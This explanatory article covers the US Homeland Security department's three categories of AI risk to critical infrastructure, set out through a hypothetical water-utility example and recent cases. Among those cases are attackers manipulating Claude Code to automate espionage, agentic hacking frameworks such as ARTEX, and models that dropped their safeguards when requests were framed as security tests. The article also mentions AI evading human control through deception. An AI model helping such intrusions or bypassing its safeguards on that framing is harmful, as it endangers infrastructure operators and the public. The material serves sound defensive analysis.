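# Department of Homeland Security categories of AI risk to critical infrastructure

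## Critical infrastructure, its federal overseers and the 2023 order on AI

The United States Department of Homeland Security (DHS) sorts the risks that artificial intelligence (AI) poses to critical infrastructure, such as power grids, hospitals and water systems, into three categories. *Attacks using AI* are physical or cyber attacks on infrastructure that AI helps to automate, enhance, plan or scale. *Attacks targeting AI systems* are attacks on the AI that supports infrastructure, for instance by manipulating it into harmful actions. *Failures in AI design and implementation* are deficiencies in the planning, structure, implementation or execution of AI that make it malfunction and harm infrastructure. The definitions come from December 2023 guidance by the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), as reproduced in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an audit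 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress. DHS included the categories in guidelines for infrastructure owners and operators in April 2024. Separately, it reported to the President that year on whether AI could help people develop or use chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

The three categories are attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures of AI within the infrastructure that involve no attacker. This division is useful to a department whose job is protection because different people can act on each category. A water utility that has never bought an AI product still has to cope with criminals who use AI to write better phishing e-mails. It is exposed to attacks on AI systems, or to design failures, only once it or a supplier uses AI, and it has some choice about where to do so. Testing, human supervision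 and a manual fallback help against design failures, while intelligence about adversaries is of little help.

### What counts as critical infrastructure

Congress wrote the legal definition of critical infrastructure into the USA PATRIOT Act shortly after the September 11, 2001, attacks. It covers physical or virtual systems and assets so vital that losing them would have "a debilitating impact" on security, the national economy, or public health or safety. Agencies still use this wording, and President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI adopted it by reference.

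The definition has been hard to apply. Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a policy history for members of Congress, describes an early attempt by DHS to list every vital asset in the country. The list grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, and the department's inspector general found petting zoos and water parks on it. A later, stricter list held 1,404 assets in May 2021, with 88 in the top tier, but officials and operators told GAO that they had little use for it. CISA has since added a set of 55 "national critical functions", such as supplying water, which lets analysts study what keeps a service running when individual assets fail. This approach probably suits AI better, because a faulty AI product bought by many small utilities could cause national harm without affecting any asset on the priority list.

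Federal policy also divides infrastructure into 16 sectors. They date from a 2013 presidential directive, and the Biden administration kept all 16 and added none in National Security Memorandum 22, issued in April 2024. Before that, DHS had suggested space and the bioeconomy as possible additions, and a council of 30 departments and agencies had reviewed the whole structure. The council's members reached consensus on their recommendations for the first time since 2013, according to CISA's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience*. AI has no sector of its own, so its risks fall to whichever agency oversees the sector that uses it.

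### Who oversees it

The government assigns each sector at least one *sector risk management agency*, the federal department or agency that leads on risk in that sector. The table follows CISA's *Sector Risk Management Agencies*.

| Lead agency | Sectors |
|---|---|
| Homeland Security | Chemical; commercial facilities; communications; critical manufacturing; dams; emergency services; information technology; nuclear reactors, materials and waste |
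| Homeland Security with the General Services Administration | Government facilities |
| Homeland Security with Transportation | Transportation systems |
| Defense | Defense industrial base |
| Energy | Energy |
| Treasury | Financial services |
| Agriculture with Health and Human Services | Food and agriculture |
| Health and Human Services | Healthcare and public health |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Water and wastewater systems |

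Each of these nine agencies is the day-to-day federal contact for its sector. It assesses risks, offers technical help and supports the response to incidents. Companies and trade associations run their own *sector coordinating councils*, which the agencies consult.

Congress created CISA in 2018 by renaming and reorganizing an existing DHS directorate, and gave it the job of coordinating national efforts to protect infrastructure. The 2024 memorandum made its director the national coordinator. *U.S. Homeland Security Launches New Critical Infrastructure Security Guidance* (2024), a news report from ASIS, an association of security professionals, notes that CISA also does the work of a sector agency in eight sectors. DHS therefore tells the other agencies how to assess AI risk and, for ten of the 16 sectors, carries out or shares in the assessment.

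In March 2025 DHS ended the legal framework under which officials and companies had held confidential talks since 2006, and it directed that most risk management functions should pass to the states. *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) describes the framework's replacement in the summer of 2026 by a new set of councils, again meant to bring federal agencies and private operators together, with an initial term of two years. In October 2026 CISA published a new strategy. MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure* reports that it gives less priority to "threat-agnostic, all-hazards approaches" and more to driving adversaries out of the most consequential systems. This wording suggests that CISA may pay less attention to AI systems that fail by themselves, without an adversary, though that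 remains an open question.

### Why most of the guidance is voluntary

CISA has described the nation's infrastructure as "largely owned and operated by the private sector", and federal agencies can seldom simply tell the owners what to do. Federal initiatives therefore depend, according to the Congressional Research Service, on whether companies are willing to take part, pay the up-front costs of better security, and report break-ins quickly even when a report might damage their reputation or bring legal trouble. Brian Harrell, a power company's security chief and a former DHS official, told ASIS that "the private sector will always be the lead" on protecting the grid and other critical functions, with government as a partner.

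One exception is that the Secretary of Energy can order grid operators to take emergency measures once the government has declared a grid security emergency. Another is a 2022 law that requires CISA to make certain infrastructure companies report cyber incidents and ransomware. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and was still collecting objections in early 2026. Brown, Brown and White (2026), in *Scope Issues For Cos. To Consider Ahead Of Cyber Rules*, expected a final version that autumn. When CISA explained the 2024 memorandum, it acknowledged "the limits of a voluntary approach" and argued for minimum requirements. The AI guidelines of April 2024 are nonetheless advice that operators can ignore.

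### Office computers and operational technology

A water utility has two kinds of computer systems. Its office network holds e-mail, customer accounts and payroll, and bills go out late if it fails. Its *operational technology* is the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment, such as pumps, tanks, valves and chemical dosers, often from a control room. If this technology fails, people may have no safe water.

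A utility's office network and its operational systems are supposed to be separate, but often they are not. GAO warns that an attacker who gets into the office network may be able to move into the operational systems and disrupt critical processes. The operational systems are also hard to defend, because a single utility may have hundreds of different components to map and keep patched. Connecting them to the internet gives attackers another way in. In April 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency and three other agencies warned that attackers affiliated with Iran had exploited, and in some cases disrupted, operational technology at drinking water and wastewater systems (EPA 2026). A few months later the American Water Works Association, citing the Federal Bureau of Investigation, reported that attackers had targeted internet-connected operational technology at utilities in at least seven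 states within weeks.

AI mistakes can do more harm in systems that control physical equipment than in office systems. An error in a customer letter drafted by a language model can embarrass a water utility, while an error by a model that adjusts chlorine levels can make people ill. Operators will probably want AI in both kinds of system. In *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, a concept note for the federal standards institute, Sheh and Stanley (2026) expect infrastructure to rely increasingly on AI across office systems, operational technology and industrial control systems.

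### The vocabulary of risk

Federal risk assessment uses a few ordinary words in fixed senses, which GAO set out when it audited the sector agencies' work on AI.

- A *threat* is a circumstance or event that could harm an organization's operations or assets, individuals, other organizations or the nation.
- A *vulnerability* is a weakness in a system, its security procedures, its internal controls or its implementation that a threat source can exploit.
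- *Likelihood* is the probability that a given threat is capable of exploiting a given vulnerability.
- *Impact* is the magnitude of the harm to expect.
- The *level of risk* is a measure that combines how probable an event is with how much harm it would do.

At the water utility, a criminal group that searches the internet for exposed controllers is a threat, and a pump controller with a factory-set password is a vulnerability. To decide how much to spend on protection, the manager also needs to estimate likelihood and impact. An assessment that leaves out likelihood cannot produce a level of risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she estimates a 2% chance of a successful intrusion each year and $5 million in damage. One common way to combine the two is to multiply them, which gives an expected loss of $100,000 a year. A 0.01% yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster gives the same result,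 but few managers would treat the two risks alike, so a useful assessment states the likelihood and impact as well as their product.

These definitions come from information security and fit some of the three DHS categories better than others. GAO's full definition of impact refers to the unauthorized disclosure, modification or destruction of information, and to the loss of information or of access to a system. This suits a hacked controller much better than a badly designed AI model, which may run a pump wrongly with full authorization and every file intact. Likelihood is similarly hard to apply to design failures, where the question is how often the system will err in conditions that nobody tested, rather than whether a hacker is able to exploit a weakness.

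### The NIST framework

The other common reference point is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, released in January 2023 for voluntary use by any organization. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the work into four functions:

- **Govern**: the organization sets its policies, assigns responsibility for AI risk and builds a culture in which people take that risk seriously.
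- **Map**: it establishes what a particular AI system is for, where it will run and whom it could affect, and so identifies the risks.
- **Measure**: it tests and monitors the system, before deployment and regularly afterwards, to analyze the risks that it has mapped.
- **Manage**: it ranks the risks, commits resources to them and plans how to respond to incidents and recover.

Govern applies throughout the other three functions. Most users would go on to Map, which should give them enough information to decide whether to build or deploy the system at all, but NIST prescribes no fixed order and warns against treating the actions as a checklist. The framework also addresses matters that the security vocabulary omits. Under Measure, for instance, an organization should demonstrate that a system can fail safely, particularly when it operates beyond the limits of its knowledge. Under Map, it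 should document the likelihood and magnitude of each identified impact, which together make up a level of risk. In 2026 NIST was revising the framework and, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, had begun work on a version for critical infrastructure.

### What Executive Order 14110 required

Both DHS schemes stem directly from *Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, and his successor revoked in January 2025. The order defines AI broadly, as any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have defined. This definition covers software that forecasts electricity demand as well as chatbots.

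Section 4.3, on infrastructure, required the sector agencies and other agencies with regulatory authority to send DHS an assessment of the risks of using AI in their sectors, first within 90 days and then at least once a year. They were to work with CISA, which would look for risks that cross sectors. They had to consider how deploying AI might make systems more vulnerable to critical failures, physical attacks and cyberattacks, and how to reduce those vulnerabilities. This wording emphasizes AI that operators themselves adopt. It barely covers attacks that use AI against an operator that has none, but CISA's categories included them. The order only encouraged independent regulators, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, to contribute.

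The Secretary of Homeland Security had 180 days, until April 27, 2024, to incorporate the NIST framework and other security guidance into safety and security guidelines for owners and operators. The guidelines would be voluntary at first, but within 240 days of their completion, the President's national security adviser and budget director were to coordinate steps by agencies to mandate all or suitable parts of them through regulation or other action. DHS dated the guidelines April 26, 2024, so the second deadline fell on December 22, four weeks before Biden left office. The order also created an advisory board on AI safety and security, with experts from companies, universities and government.

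Section 4.4 also gave DHS 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to develop or produce CBRN threats, especially biological weapons, and how AI might help counter them. The Secretary was to consult AI laboratories, academics, outside evaluators and the Department of Energy, then report to the President on which types of AI model pose such risks and how the government should regulate or oversee their training, release and use. The department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office was responsible for the work. Its report was meant to inform federal policy on AI models, whereas the infrastructure guidelines were for operators, such as utilities and hospitals, managing their own systems.

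The order also gave three examples of how a large general-purpose model could pose a serious danger: it might make CBRN weapons much easier for non-experts to design or acquire, enable powerful cyber attacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, or evade human control through deception or obfuscation. DHS's CBRN report addressed the first, and the category of attacks using AI covers the second. Neither scheme has a category for evasion of human control, so an infrastructure operator would have to classify it as a failure in design and implementation, alongside faulty sensors and poor training data.

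## How the three categories were drawn up, 2023 to April 2024

Executive Order 14110 gave the sector agencies 90 days to assess the risks of AI in their sectors but little instruction on how to do it, so CISA supplied a method. On November 6, 2023, a week after President Biden signed the order, CISA's National Risk Management Center held a workshop for agency officials on risks that cross sectors. CISA told GAO that the workshop informed its guidance, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Categories and Mitigation Strategies for Critical Infrastructure*. CISA also gave the agencies a template for their assessments, with sections for the method, the uses of AI in the sector, the risks and the ways to reduce them. Both documents included the three risk categories, which GAO calls a "preliminary set".

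GAO gives inconsistent dates for when the agencies received these documents. Its main account dates both to December 2023, but a footnote dates the template to November, and a later passage refers to "November 2023 guidance and template". The guidance itself is dated December, so the agencies had at most 59 days to apply it before the assessments were due on January 29, 2024.

GAO's chronology shows that CISA had at least a preliminary version of the three categories before the agencies wrote their assessments, and that the agencies had the headings in front of them as they wrote. The fact that the assessments fit the categories is therefore weak evidence for the scheme. An official worried about a risk outside all three may have had no obvious place to put it. Some later accounts present the categories as a result of the assessments. Reed, for example, writes in *Inside the DHS's AI security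 guidelines for critical infrastructure* that CISA developed them in its analysis across sectors, which came after the assessments.

### From 17 assessments to one set of guidelines

Nine agencies sent DHS 17 assessments. Sixteen covered the sectors, and one covered election infrastructure, such as voter registration databases and polling places, which formally belongs to the government facilities sector. CISA drew up the categories used in the assessments and later analyzed the results. GAO also lists it as the sole responsible agency for nine of the 17.

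The agencies reviewed published literature and consulted groups outside government. Of the 18 sector coordinating councils that GAO asked, 17 said their agency had sought their views on AI risk. But CISA officials told GAO that the technology was still emerging and that historical data were limited. The officials concentrated on listing uses of AI and finding risk information relevant to each.

CISA then combined the results into a cross-sector analysis. According to Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure*, CISA also drew on assessments by independent regulators, which GAO did not include in its count of 17. The analysis described how the sectors used AI and gave a first examination of their shared risks under the three headings. DHS added material from existing federal policy and the NIST framework. CISA led the drafting, and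 DHS worked on the text with the Commerce Department, the sector agencies and regulators.

The resulting document is 28 pages long, according to SC Media's *Defending infrastructure, securing systems key to CISA’s new AI guidelines*. DHS dated it April 26, 2024, and announced it on April 29, along with its CBRN report.

### What the agencies reported about AI in their sectors

The agencies identified more than 150 beneficial uses of AI, which CISA sorted into ten groups. GAO's counts, listed below, total exactly 150.

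| Group | Uses | What the AI is for |
|---|---|---|
| Operational awareness | 22 | A clearer picture of how operations are running |
| Performance optimization | 22 | More efficient processes, such as supply chains |
| Automation of operations | 21 | Routine tasks, such as data entry |
| Event detection | 19 | Noticing changes, such as an unusual heart rate |
| Forecasting | 16 | Predictions from current and past data |
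| Research and development | 14 | New products, services or technologies |
| Systems planning | 14 | The design of new systems |
| Customer service automation | 10 | Answers to common questions |
| Modeling and simulation | 7 | Simulations of real situations, such as road traffic |
| Physical security | 5 | Protection of sites, for instance through surveillance |

These figures count the uses that agencies named, which could be potential or actual, so they do not measure adoption. Performance optimization is tied for first in the table, but the agencies reported relatively low current adoption for optimization, forecasting, modeling and simulation. According to the guidelines, as quoted by Industrial Cyber, this is because such uses produce more uncertain outputs or rely on more complex logic.

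Most of the common uses involved *predictive AI*, which finds patterns in data and makes forecasts, rather than generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The agencies said that their sectors had adopted AI mainly for functions that were already partly automated, and that they expected more complex uses later. Most assessments described adoption as increasing, and DHS recognized that generative AI might change the pattern in later rounds of assessments. In early 2024, then, officials typically had in mind a model that forecast demand or flagged a fault and was used alongside established equipment and procedures.

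DHS did not list the individual uses, so outsiders could learn little more from the guidelines. For *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, a report on a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Crichton, Ji and colleagues (2024) searched other government reports and academic literature for examples in finance, energy and water. They often could not tell whether a source referred to generative AI or an older kind, or whether anyone had deployed the system outside a laboratory. They found no explicit example of generative AI in operational technology, but they searched only three sectors and relied on published sources, so this does not show that nobody was using it.

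### The sorting rule

In the guidance that GAO reproduces, CISA gives social engineering as an example of an attack using AI. In social engineering, an attacker tricks people into revealing sensitive information or compromising security. CISA's definition of failures in design and implementation covers unintended behavior as well as malfunctions, so it can include a model that runs as built but is poorly suited to its task.

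The three definitions can be read as a sorting rule, although CISA does not word them that way. If there was no attacker, the event is a failure in design or implementation. If there was one, the classification depends on whether AI was the attacker's tool, the target, or both.

Under this rule, a careless employee who enters the wrong reservoir level into a model causes a failure in implementation, since carelessness is not an attack. A burglar who cuts a pump's power cable falls outside the scheme because AI played no part. Poor upkeep is less obvious because the December 2023 definition does not mention it. Reed's summary of the April guidelines adds "maintenance" to the list of deficiencies, which would cover a model that nobody has updated since the utility replaced its sensors.

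The rule classifies events by cause. If a town loses its drinking water, the event falls into one category if a criminal emptied the tank and another if a bad forecast did, although the emergency is the same. The categories help an operator choose precautions, but they do not show which risk is largest.

### One example: a model that schedules pumps

Suppose a small utility pumps treated water into a 2-million-gallon tank, which supplies the town by gravity. Electricity is expensive from 5 to 10 p.m., so the utility uses a machine learning model to schedule its pumps. The model forecasts evening demand from years of sensor readings. It then runs the pumps before 5 p.m. to store enough water that they can stay off until 10 p.m. and still leave 500,000 gallons in reserve for fires. On a normal evening the town uses 300,000 gallons an hour, or 1.5 million in all, so the tank needs to be full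 at 5 p.m.

The utility and its figures are hypothetical. In the sources they examined, Crichton and colleagues found no current or near-term uses of AI in the water sector's office systems or operational technology. But CISA's ten groups include both optimization and forecasting, and the example is simple enough to follow through all three risk categories.

An attack can use AI even if the scheduling model plays no part in it. For example, a criminal uses a language model to write e-mails to the control room in the style of the pump manufacturer. One operator believes the message and gives away a password. The criminal logs in and stops the pumps in the afternoon, which leaves the tank half empty when the evening begins.

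An intruder could instead target the AI system by altering the stored sensor readings so that past evening use appears 20% lower than it was. After the utility retrains the model on this history, the forecast falls to 240,000 gallons an hour, or 1.2 million for the evening, and the pumps fill the tank to only 1.7 million. The town uses its usual 1.5 million, leaving 200,000 gallons in the tank at 10 p.m., less than half the intended reserve.

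In a drought, with no attacker involved, households water their gardens in the evening, and use rises to 380,000 gallons an hour. The training data contain no comparable summer, so the model still forecasts 300,000. The tank starts full, the town draws 1.9 million gallons, and only 100,000 remain. This is a failure in design and implementation, because the utility relied on the model in conditions nobody had prepared it for.

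Corrupted data looks much like drought from the control room because the tank empties faster than forecast in both cases. Operators may not learn for weeks whether anyone tampered with the data. They have to restore the water level before they can classify the event, so the categories are more useful for planning beforehand and investigating afterwards than during the emergency.

Some events belong in two categories. Suppose the intruder trains a model to find the smallest changes to the sensor history that would lower the forecast enough to drain the reserve. He makes only those changes, and they pass the utility's routine checks. He has used AI to attack an AI system, so both definitions apply. Recording both is useful because the two kinds of attack call for different precautions. Restricting access to the sensor archive protects the scheduling model however the intruder designs his changes.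 But the utility also has to consider that checks meant to catch crude tampering may miss changes optimized by an AI system. If the utility had never compared its sensor history with customers' water meters, the third category could arguably apply too.

### The Department of Energy's four categories

The Department of Energy, one of the nine agencies, divided the risks differently in its own report on AI, published in April 2024. *DOE Delivers Initial Risk Assessment on Artificial Intelligence for Critical Energy Infrastructure* lists unintentional failures, adversarial attacks on AI systems, hostile applications of AI, and compromise of the AI software supply chain. The first three correspond closely to the DHS categories. The report adds the supply chain, meaning the companies, software components, data and ready-made models that contribute to an AI product before the operator receives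 it.

Applied to the water utility, the two schemes would probably give these results:

| Event | DHS | Department of Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals use AI to write phishing e-mails to operators | Attack using AI | Hostile application |
| An intruder corrupts the sensor history | Attack targeting AI systems | Adversarial attack |
| A drought differs from the training data | Failure in design and implementation | Unintentional failure |
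| An intruder uses AI to design the false readings | Attack using AI and attack targeting AI systems | Hostile application and adversarial attack |
| An attacker tampers with the vendor's model before delivery | Attack targeting AI systems, possibly also a failure in design and implementation | Supply chain compromise |

DHS put supply chain risks in more than one category. *Security Snippets*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists supply chain vulnerabilities under design and implementation, and the use of AI to break into supply chains under attacks using AI. Tampering with a vendor's model seems to belong under attacks targeting AI systems. A utility manager who wanted to know what could go wrong with a purchased product would have to look under all three categories.

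The Energy Department's fourth category puts that question in one place and focuses on the purchase, when the utility can still ask for evidence or choose another vendor. By 2024, attackers had already placed malicious models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, according to Dark Reading's *Feds*. A utility that never visits the site could still receive such a model inside a vendor's product.

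The Energy Department's fourth category, supply chain risk, makes its list less consistent because it describes how a risk arrives, while the other categories describe what kind of risk it is. Tampering with a vendor's model, for example, is also an adversarial attack against AI, so the department's analysts would need another rule to avoid counting it twice. DHS sorts risks only by the role of AI and whether there is an attacker, which makes it easier to compare a bank with a power plant. The Energy Department's list is probably the better checklist for a small utility that buys all its software.

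Crichton and colleagues used only two categories, separating the malicious use of AI against infrastructure from the vulnerabilities and failures of AI that operators deploy. This groups the corrupted sensor history with the drought, as risks the utility took on when it adopted the model, and separates them from the phishing e-mails, which it faces anyway. The two categories suit a board deciding whether to buy the model, but the security staff who must then protect it need the finer DHS distinction because they have to plan for intruders as well as droughts.

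### What DHS advised operators to do

DHS arranged its advice under the four functions of the NIST framework: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. The account below is based on trade press summaries, and its applications to the water utility are illustrations.

Under Govern, DHS told operators to build AI into their existing risk management. Paganini (2024), in *CISA guidelines to protect critical infrastructure against AI-based threats*, quotes its call for leaders to "take ownership of safety and security outcomes". DHS also wanted procedures for reporting AI security threats, according to PYMNTS's *US Issues Stark Warning on AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure*. The utility's general manager could start by making the head of operations responsible for the pump-scheduling model, with written authority to switch it off. Assigning that responsibility can be harder than it sounds. One participant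 at the Georgetown workshop described AI risk as a "hot potato" that executives pass to one another.

Duo's *DHS Releases AI Security Guidance for Critical Infrastructure* also quotes DHS's advice that operators find out where they depend on AI vendors and "share and delineate mitigation responsibilities accordingly". The utility's contract could state who retrains the model, who tests it afterwards, and how soon the vendor must report a flaw. Without such terms, each side may assume the other is checking the sensor data.

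Map begins with an inventory. In Reed's summary, operators should list every current or proposed use of AI and document the risks of each in its context, including all three DHS categories. The entry for the pump model would name its vendor, its data sources and the equipment it controls, then list the phishing, the corrupted history and the drought as risks. Malcolm Harkins, an executive at the AI security company HiddenLayer, told Dark Reading that companies must also ask where suppliers have added AI to products already in use. At the utility, those products might include the e-mail filter or the billing software.

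Reed reports that under Measure, operators can develop their own processes for testing, evaluation, verification and validation, and should keep testing AI systems for errors and vulnerabilities once they are in use. The utility could simulate evenings on which demand exceeds the forecast by 10%, 20% and 30%, and record the water level at 10 p.m. With 10% more demand, the town would use 1.65 million gallons, and a tank that started full would hold 350,000 at the end of the evening, well below the reserve. The utility would learn before any drought that its schedule had no safety margin. It could also test whether its checks catch falsified sensor readings.

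Under Manage, the utility acts on what it has found. The sector agencies had recommended human monitoring of automated processes, and the utility could make this a firm rule. If use exceeds the forecast by more than 10% for an hour, an operator takes over from the model and starts the pumps, which can lift 250,000 gallons an hour. In the drought, use at 6 p.m. is already 27% above the forecast and the tank holds 1.62 million gallons. With the pumps running, the tank loses 130,000 gallons an hour instead of 380,000, and 1.1 million gallons remain at 10 p.m. The same rule leaves 1.2 million gallons in the case of the corrupted history, and the operator does not need to know which of the two events is happening.

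The rule's limits show why a utility should work through each category separately. It doesn't prevent a criminal with a stolen password from stopping the pumps. It also fails if an attacker falsifies the live readings as well as the stored ones. Remote services are another concern. Phil Tonkin of Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, told Dark Reading that the most advanced models run in the cloud, so operational technology that uses them needs a trusted connection to the outside. He recommended sending as little data as possible and monitoring traffic in both directions.

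DHS largely left such technical details to operators. It told them to account for their own sector and circumstances, and said individual sectors might refine the advice. Joseph Thacker, an engineer at the software security company AppOmni, told SC Media that the strategic recommendations were useful but that operators would need "concrete technical guidance", such as configuration checklists and sample code. Harkins compared the four functions to good chapter headings, and said success would depend on how thoroughly a company carried them out.

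Operators also had to set priorities without much help from the federal assessments, none of which had fully measured the level of risk, as GAO later found. A large power company can pay specialists to estimate how often a model will fail, but a town's water utility may have nobody to do this. WaterISAC's *Passthrough* (2024), a notice from the water sector's center for sharing security information, announced the guidelines on May 2, 2024, three days after their release. But participants at the Georgetown workshop that June saw large differences in resources between operators, and concluded that the poorer ones would need money, trained staff and data as well as advice.

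## Attacks using AI and attacks targeting AI systems

The April 2024 DHS guidelines list several kinds of attacks using AI, which Hogan Lovells summarizes as physical attacks by autonomous systems, AI-enabled supply chain compromises, autonomous malware, social engineering and theft of intellectual property. All but the physical attacks and social engineering are cyber compromises, in which someone breaks into a computer system or plants software in it.

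### Where AI saves an attacker work

Intruders usually work in stages. They look for weaknesses in a target, get into the network, gain administrator privileges, move to the systems they want, and steal data or do damage. Older tools could scan thousands of addresses for known flaws, but a skilled person had to read the results and decide what to try next. A language model can do much of this reading and deciding, which reduces the skilled labor needed at nearly every stage.

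In social engineering, AI mainly reduces the time needed to deceive each target. A criminal who wants to fool a control-room operator has to find out who supplies the utility's pumps and how that company writes to its customers. This research might take a person an hour, but a language model can do it in seconds for each of a thousand operators. AI can also imitate a face during a live call. Amazon's threat researchers described attackers who used real-time deepfakes to get past identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026).

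In an automated physical attack, AI replaces the pilot or driver. A drone that recognizes its target does not need a person to steer it, and one attacker could send several at once. The attacker would still have to obtain the drones and whatever they carry. The incidents described below were all computer intrusions, so they provide little evidence of how likely such a physical attack is.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

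In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, detected suspicious activity by some of its users. Two months later it published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that the attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to automate 80–90% of the work of an intrusion, from finding weaknesses to collecting files to steal. They targeted about 30 organizations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government. Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

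Anthropic could see what the attackers asked its model to do, so it was better placed than any victim to estimate the AI's share of the work, but outsiders cannot easily check its percentage. The figure also does not measure how often the attacks succeeded. Even so, the campaign is good evidence that a capable group had handed most stages of an intrusion to AI by late 2025.

The campaign belongs only under attacks using AI, even though the attackers had to manipulate Claude Code into helping them. The DHS category of attacks targeting AI systems covers AI that supports critical infrastructure, and Claude Code was the attackers' tool.

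### A simulated attack in 32 steps

Investigators of a real campaign rarely learn how often the same method failed elsewhere, but evaluators can repeat a simulated attack under fixed conditions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, uses a simulation called The Last Ones, described in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). An AI agent has to steal sensitive data from a protected database inside a simulated corporate network. To reach it, the agent must move across several machines, steal credentials, exploit flaws and reverse-engineer programs.

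The attack has 32 steps, which the evaluators group into nine milestones, and an agent earns credit for each milestone it reaches. The agent's model reasons, acts and reads the result in a loop, with access to a standard set of security-testing tools. The evaluators make five separate runs and allow up to 100 million *tokens*, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. When a run grows too long for the model's working memory, the software condenses the earlier part.

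Long chains are hard because errors accumulate. If an agent had a 90% chance of completing each step and could never retry, it would complete all 32 steps in about 3% of runs (0.9³²). At 95% per step it would finish in 19% of runs, and at 99% in 72%. A modest gain in reliability per step can therefore greatly increase how often an agent finishes. Real agents can retry, but retries use tokens, so a test with a small token budget may understate what an attacker with more money could achieve.

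Five runs give only a rough estimate of a success rate. A model that finished once in five runs would score 20%, but the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 1% to 72%. The milestones also measure only progress toward the database, so they don't show whether a security team would have caught the agent on the way. The simulated target is an office network, and an agent that can steal a company's data may still know too little about water treatment to disrupt it, although it could reach the operational systems if they are poorly separated from the office network.

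### From office networks to industrial controllers

On August 19, 2026, five US agencies, including CISA and the National Security Agency, warned of AI-assisted attacks on a widely used series of Siemens programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that directly control equipment such as pumps. SC Media's *Unspecified actors making AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure* lists manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial facilities as the sectors most at risk. The agencies did not identify the attackers.

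The attackers used internet scanning services to find exposed controllers and disguised their malware as monitoring tools. The agencies wrote of "AI-assisted development", which suggests that AI helped prepare the malware but did not necessarily direct the attacks as they happened. TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* quotes the agencies as saying that AI-generated scripts were "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to build working tools. This matters particularly for operational technology, because industrial controllers differ from office computers and the need to learn about them used to keep some intruders away.

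More automated attacks spread that autumn. An *agentic offensive framework* is software that connects a language model to hacking tools so that AI agents can carry out the stages of an intrusion. One such framework, ARTEX, appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026. Its developer said he meant it for authorized security testing and withdrew it on October 8 after reports of abuse, but copies and a commercial version still circulate. According to NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026), the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) said in a November 13 alert that attackers had used ARTEX since at least August. The targeted sectors included energy, healthcare and financial services.

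ARTEX has no model of its own, so its agents use an outside model to turn a user's plain-language goal into commands. The FBI found that attackers mostly chose Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, which are cheap and showed no observable guardrails when users described their requests as security tests. One AI company's safeguards therefore do little to stop an attacker who can switch to another company's model.

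The figures in the FBI's alert need some care:

- Some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. IBTimes Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* (2026) notes that this was a fastest case, not an average.
- Attackers tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 organizations that used a ConnectWise backup service. The Vanguard USA reports that the attackers gained access to them, but IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) explains that the figure counts attempts, not confirmed breaches.
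- Researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control consoles exposed on the internet. Nobody knows how many of them belonged to criminals.

The FBI did not name any hospital or government department that attackers had breached with ARTEX. The theft of personal data on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions is stronger evidence of harm.

CISA went further in its November 30 alert, saying it had "observed and responded to numerous incidents" involving such frameworks at federal agencies, at state, local, tribal and territorial governments, and at critical infrastructure organizations, as Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) reports. It named ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and CyberStrikeAI. CISA gave no number of incidents, MeriTalk notes, so the alert can't be used to estimate how common these attacks are or to compare sectors. People directed the attacks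 in the alert, unlike the 2026 intrusions by AI agents acting without an attacker's direction.

### Speed, scale and technique

CISA wrote that the frameworks let attackers work faster, reach more organizations and try more routes into each one, but "do not change the tactics, techniques, and procedures" of attackers or the vulnerabilities they target.

The known cases largely support this. The South Korean institutions lacked basic protections such as multifactor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password. The Siemens controllers were reachable from the internet, and many such devices run outdated software with weak passwords. CISA therefore recommended familiar measures: exposing fewer systems to the internet, installing security updates, using login methods that resist phishing, giving each account only the access it needs, and dividing the network so that an intruder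 cannot move freely. Utilities that took these steps before ARTEX existed would not need to redo them.

But a large enough change in scale can expose an organization to new attackers. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, argues that skilled attackers used to be scarce, so they concentrated on valuable targets, and everyone else faced only crude automated scanning. AI agents make it practical to look closely at an ordinary organization's old software, forgotten web addresses and archived pages.

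Suppose, hypothetically, that a criminal spends $2,000 in labor to study one small utility by hand, and that one utility in 100 pays a $50,000 ransom. His expected income is $500 per utility, so he loses $1,500 on each and looks for richer victims. If an AI agent does the same work for $50, he gains $450 on each and has a reason to attack every small utility he can find. The likelihood of an attack, and therefore the level of risk, rises sharply even though his techniques and the utilities' weaknesses haven't changed.

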